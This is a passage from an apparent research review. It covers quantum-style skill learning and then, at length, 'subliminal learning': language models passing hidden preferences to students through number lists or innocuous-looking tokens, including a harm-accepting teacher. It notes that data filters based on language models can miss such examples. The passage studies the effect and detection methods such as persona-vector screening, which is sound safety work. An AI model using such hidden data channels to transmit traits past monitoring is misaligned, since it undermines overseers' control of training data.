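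They then used this model to help train an ordinary ten-layer transformer. The transformer had to predict the right words, and the change each layer made to the activations had to match the output of the corresponding level of the program-based model. After training, the transformer ran without the program-based model.

| Test numbers | Ordinary training | With the program-based target |
|---|---|---|
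| All lengths | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Zeros between other digits | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 or more, with a last group of three digits between 001 and 099 | 50.5% | 89.9% |

These large gains show that a description in terms of quanta can be useful for supervision, but they are not evidence that the ordinary transformer had learned in the same units. The 20 steps came from people who already knew how to name numbers, not from the transformer's training run. If anything, the improvement suggests that ordinary training had failed to produce some of those steps.

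It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the particular steps and their order. Testing targets that belong to the wrong layer or the wrong number would show whether any extra target of this kind helps, but Minniti and colleagues have not yet done this. Their comparison used a single seed.

### From number names to ordinary text

Parity and number naming both have short, known procedures, so researchers can say in advance what a sensible unit would be. Minniti and colleagues have not applied their method to natural language or to a large language model. They acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines, in which case there would be no single moment when a model acquires them.

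The evidence from language models is ambiguous. Michaud and colleagues examined how the loss on individual tokens changes with the size of the model. For some tokens the loss drops at one size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single quantum. For most tokens it drops at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues explain by supposing that several quanta contribute to the prediction. That may be right, but a theory that attributes sharp curves to one quantum and smooth curves to many can fit almost any curve unless researchers identify the quanta independently.

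Other theories use similar units but predict different timing. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which derives a power-law distribution of subtasks, suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel instead of one by one. In one model from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network trained with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes learns the n-th skill after a time proportional to n, not n^(α+1). Two networks could therefore learn the same skills in the same order from the same data, but at different times, because their learning rules differ.

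A stronger test of quanta in language would identify them in one training run and count how often ordinary text requires each. If quanta are a good unit, these counts should predict the order of learning in a run with a new random seed better than the frequencies of words and short phrases do.

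## Fine-tuning that passes on a preference through unrelated numbers

Word or task counts can predict what a network learns only if researchers can tell what a training text teaches. In subliminal learning they cannot, because a language model comes to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers written by another model with that preference. Each level of description leads to a different prediction about when this should happen. If the statistics of the numbers are responsible, any capable model that trains on them should acquire the preference. If the parameters are responsible, only a model whose weights closely match those of the model that wrote the numbers should acquire it. If a feature is responsible, transfer should depend on how the two models represent cats.

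### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, using a system prompt, which is an instruction placed ahead of the conversation. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already finished its main training.)

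In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 10,000 number lists per teacher. A typical request was to continue "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. The student was never given the instruction about cats, but when the researchers later asked for its favourite animal, its answer was often cats.

The lists of numbers seemed to hold information that only a copy of the teacher's original model could use. Students built from a different base model did not acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also found that other language models could not detect it, either when asked to judge the lists or when given them as examples in a prompt. Those models should have been able to find a hint in the numbers, such as a teacher that loves cats writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Shuffling the numbers across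 the teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect, even though it kept every nine.

### Why a copy moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that such a student should move towards its teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in two equations. Teacher and student start fine-tuning from the same weights, and Δ is the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. J is a matrix of slopes, which gives the effect of each parameter on the outputs that the student will copy. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on half the squared difference then moves the student's weights by

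δ = ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on the copied outputs.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the copied output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either. If the teacher's weights have moved by 0.3 and −0.1, its output has risen by 0.2. With η = 0.5, the student raises both weights by 0.1. Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between their weights still falls from 0.32 to 0.28.

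If the teacher's change was itself one small gradient step on some other loss L, with learning rate η_T, then Δ = −η_T∇L. The student's step changes that loss by about

∇L·δ = −(η/η_T)‖JΔ‖²

So the student improves on the teacher's task without seeing it. The meaning of the copied outputs appears nowhere in the argument.

A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates this. A teacher network with ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning learns to classify MNIST digits. A student with the same random initial weights then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of pure noise. The student classifies digits far better than chance, even though it is never trained on a digit or a label. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain the transfer with the same kind of gradient similarity that Domingos used, here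 between the gradient of a digit output for a real image and the gradient of an extra output for noise. They find that shared initial weights are essential in this experiment. One likely reason is that the student never trains its connections to the digit outputs directly, so these connections can classify digits correctly from the copied features only if they match the teacher's.

The proof covers only the first step from a shared starting point. In the digit experiment, Zhang and Chen found that students did better as the teacher moved away from that point, then worse once it had moved too far. Shared weights also did not guarantee transfer. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to classify digits correctly but confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only its outputs for digits. A narrow fully connected network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while convolutional networks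 picked up almost none.

### Models that share less

The proof shows that shared weights help transfer, but not that they are necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether they are in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They fine-tuned teachers to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number lists. Control students trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. They compared teacher-student pairs that shared their random initial weights, the order of their original training data, both or neither. For OLMo models with about a billion parameters, they varied the training corpus instead of the order.

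A run counted as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gains are percentage-point differences between each successful student and its matched control.

| Shared by teacher and student | Successful runs, Pythia | Median gain, Pythia | Successful runs, OLMo | Median gain, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
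| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The medians cover only the successful runs. In Pythia, 81% of the students in the bottom row failed to beat the best control, so the typical student in that row gained less than the table suggests, and the true gap between the top and bottom rows is wider. But 5,010 students in the bottom row succeeded, one of them gaining 61.1 points, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586 successes. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, so transfer does not require shared initial weights. In OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no clear advantage.

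Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue instead that shared initialisation is required. They think that a teacher's preference changes its numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and that a student can learn the preference from those numbers only if it has the same connections. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They reasoned that the noise should have weakened transfer if meaningful connections had carried the preference.

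The experiment supports the idea that accidental connections play a role, although noise might also make a model easier to change. Giving the teacher and the student different noise would help separate the two explanations. But Hadley and Gultepe did not compare models with different initial weights. Tang and colleagues' results contradict the claim that transfer requires shared initial weights. A weaker version of the claim fits the Pythia results well, since most of the transfer disappears when the models differ.

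"Initialisation" can also mean either the random weights before any training or the weights at the start of fine-tuning. The proof concerns the second, which are identical only when teacher and student come from the same trained model. Two Pythia models that began with the same random weights but saw the data in different orders have very different weights by then. When Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia with the original initial weights and data order on different hardware, transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Tiny numerical differences had apparently grown during training, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues. The proof can therefore help explain the top row of the table, but not why the other rows are above zero.

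Closeness in parameter space is not all that determines how well a student learns a preference from a teacher. If it were, a student should learn best from a teacher at its own stage of training. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 Pythia checkpoints and found that numbers from a teacher based on step 85,000 affected later students more than they affected a student from step 85,000. For each model, they could explain 95% to 98% of the variation in results by multiplying one value for the teacher's checkpoint by another for the student's, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one therefore develop separately, and a shared starting point does not predict either.

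### What number frequencies carry

Tang and colleagues next checked whether the numbers themselves carried the preference or whether their order mattered. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then replaced every number in another model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The numbers in the new lists had no connection to one another or to the request.

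These artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia and with four different animals, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models that learned to prefer elephants. Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers assigned the same set of frequencies to different numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

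The high figures for Pythia need careful interpretation because fine-tuning had trained these teachers to stop early, so most of their answers contained only one number and had almost no order to destroy. The artificial lists contained about ten numbers. For one model and animal, they kept 62% of the transfer, but only 29% when the researchers cut them to a single number. Among teachers that wrote longer answers, the full artificial lists kept 11% on average at the final checkpoint. Answer length may partly explain why Cloud and colleagues, whose larger models wrote longer lists, found that shuffling removed most of the effect.

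A data statistic can thus carry much of the signal without explaining why the student's preference changes. A reader couldn't predict from the frequency of 087 that a student will start to like dogs. The effect also depends on the student's state, since early Pythia checkpoints responded weakly to the same lists that changed later ones a great deal. Checkpoints that responded more to the real lists also tended to respond more to the artificial lists, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

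### A few decisive tokens

Another explanation is that particular positions in the lists carry the signal. At most positions, a teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls would write the same next token. Simon Schrodi and colleagues call the few positions where the teachers would differ divergence tokens. Students trained only on these tokens still acquired the preference, and leaving them out of the loss greatly weakened transfer.

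Zur and colleagues had proposed that some numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they excluded the entangled numbers, so entanglement cannot fully explain the transfer.

The divergence tokens may not hold all of the signal either. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment that masked the first token in each list at which the teacher disagreed with the original model, which removed fewer than 6% of the tokens. With 10,000 lists, masking reduced the measure of transfer from 2.0 to 1.1, but with 60,000 it reduced it only from 8.5 to 7.1. The result shows that a student with enough data can recover much of the preference without the first disagreement in each list. This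 does not contradict Schrodi and colleagues, since a list can contain later divergence tokens.

Such tokens can look innocuous. *Imprinting* (2026) examines ordinary written answers from two teachers, one trained to avoid harm and the other to accept it. Divergence tokens made up about 2% of positions, and for the harm-avoiding teacher they were concentrated in function words such as articles and prepositions.

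This account, like dividing a gradient step among training examples, identifies which part of the data matters. It does not explain why learning to write one number instead of another should change a model's favourite animal, which researchers can only learn by examining the student model's internals.

### A direction in the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a direction. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal (v_teacher), and the average change in the student's activations after fine-tuning, without any such instruction (v_student). During fine-tuning, v_student became closely aligned with v_teacher.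 For students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at about 0.1.

They then intervened on both vectors, mainly in Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher while the instructed teacher writes numbers | Transfer almost disappears |
| Add v_teacher to an uninstructed teacher | Its numbers pass on the preference |
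| Undo the student's change along v_student | More than half of the acquired preference disappears |
| Add v_student to the original model | The preference appears without fine-tuning |

The first two interventions change the training data and then train a new student, so they are stronger evidence about learning than removing a direction from a finished model.

The account also explains how unrelated numbers can pass on a preference. Adding a vector for cats changes what a model writes about animals and has side effects on unrelated outputs, including numbers. A student can learn to reproduce these side effects by acquiring the vector, which then also changes what the student writes about animals. The side effects differ between models, so transfer from one model to another should be weak. Consistent with this, adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

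The experiments usually need tens of thousands of lists. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this to noise, since the student has to estimate the teacher's vector from randomly sampled numbers. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled text, a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which also gives the student a more direct signal.

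To find out which preferences would transfer, Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. They added each animal's v_teacher to the original model and recorded how often it then named that animal. This frequency correlated with the preference students later acquired (ρ = 0.752). Students acquired no preference for the four animals whose vectors had no effect, including raccoons and frogs.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 102 Pythia teachers that had learned to prefer dogs. The effect of a teacher's vector had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with transfer. The strength of the teacher's own preference for dogs, which is a simpler measurement, had a correlation of 0.86. After they controlled for this preference, the correlation for the vector's effect was −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero.

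The vector therefore predicts no better than the teacher's answers about its favourite animal, at least in this model. It could still have a causal role. If the vector is how the teacher holds its preference, controlling for the preference would also remove the vector's contribution. Many vectors were also so effective that the measure was near its maximum and could not distinguish between teachers. The comparisons differed too, since Blank and colleagues compared different animals, whereas Tang and colleagues compared teachers with the same animal. The interventions remain the best evidence for the vector's causal role.

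Hadley and Gultepe found a more serious problem. They created some teachers by adding a vector and others with a system prompt. Students of the teachers with an added vector reproduced it at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, although in some cases they acquired the preference at least as strongly. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who mostly used prompted teachers. But the two groups used different models and defined the reference vector differently. Hadley and Gultepe calculated theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and an instruction to love cats may shift the activations in a different direction.

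### What the student acquires

Students may learn the topic of a teacher's preference more than the preference itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. However, students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named these as their favourite.

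Fine-tuning often strengthens related traits in the student as well. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that liked emerald could increase a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. The gains were concentrated among similar colours, animals or cities, which is hard to explain if the link between preferences and numbers is entirely accidental.

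The preference can also depend on the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained one student with Qwen's standard system prompt, which names the model. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals. This fell to 20% with a prompt that named ChatGPT and to 13% with no prompt.

The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. At ranks below 64, the strongest direction in each correction alone produced most of the preference. A one-direction correction has the form u vᵀ, which adds the vector u to the activations in proportion to how well the input matches v. If v matches the tokens for "Qwen", the model will add u only when that name is present. In this case, the change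 in parameters and the use of a feature are the same event, as they are for a mode in a linear network.

LoRA and adaptive learning rules such as Adam affect how easily a preference spreads, but neither is necessary. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA because transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found that it needed both LoRA and an adaptive learning rule. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia by training all the weights with plain SGD, once they had tuned the learning rate, although strong transfer came with some damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

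### Predicting the effect of fine-tuning data

In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used directions to predict changes in character. To find the vector for a trait, they prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that these vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Adding a vector to the activations strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

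The method can also screen data before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes measuring how far a training example's activations differ from the original model's along the persona vector. Examples with a large difference are likely to shift the trait, and filters based on language models miss some of them. This goes further than Blank and colleagues' correlation because it makes predictions about individual examples.

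Zhao and Zhong provide the closest comparison for number lists. For 30 traits at a time, they tried to predict how much a teacher with one trait would raise every other trait in its student. One predictor was how similarly two traits changed the teacher's number probabilities. Another added the teacher's direction to the original model and measured the effect on each answer. The correlations with actual transfer in Qwen were as follows:

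| Predictor | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar changes in number probabilities | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Effect of adding the teacher's direction | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Information in entangled numbers | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

The direction did better than the number probabilities in all 12 settings tested, but in the four shown here it explained more than half of the variation only for colours. It also requires access to the teacher, which someone who receives only the finished dataset may not have.

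Screening number lists with persona vectors could also be difficult because there is no obvious reason for a list of numbers to activate a direction for cats. An example of flattery, by contrast, probably activates a direction for flattery when a model reads it. Hadley and Gultepe found no correlation with the teacher's vector in the original model's activations on such lists, but they did find one in the gradients for lists written by teachers with an added vector. Blank and colleagues also found a small but consistent component along v_teacher in the gradients for lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The trait seems easier to detect in how training on the lists would change the model than in the model's activations when it reads them.
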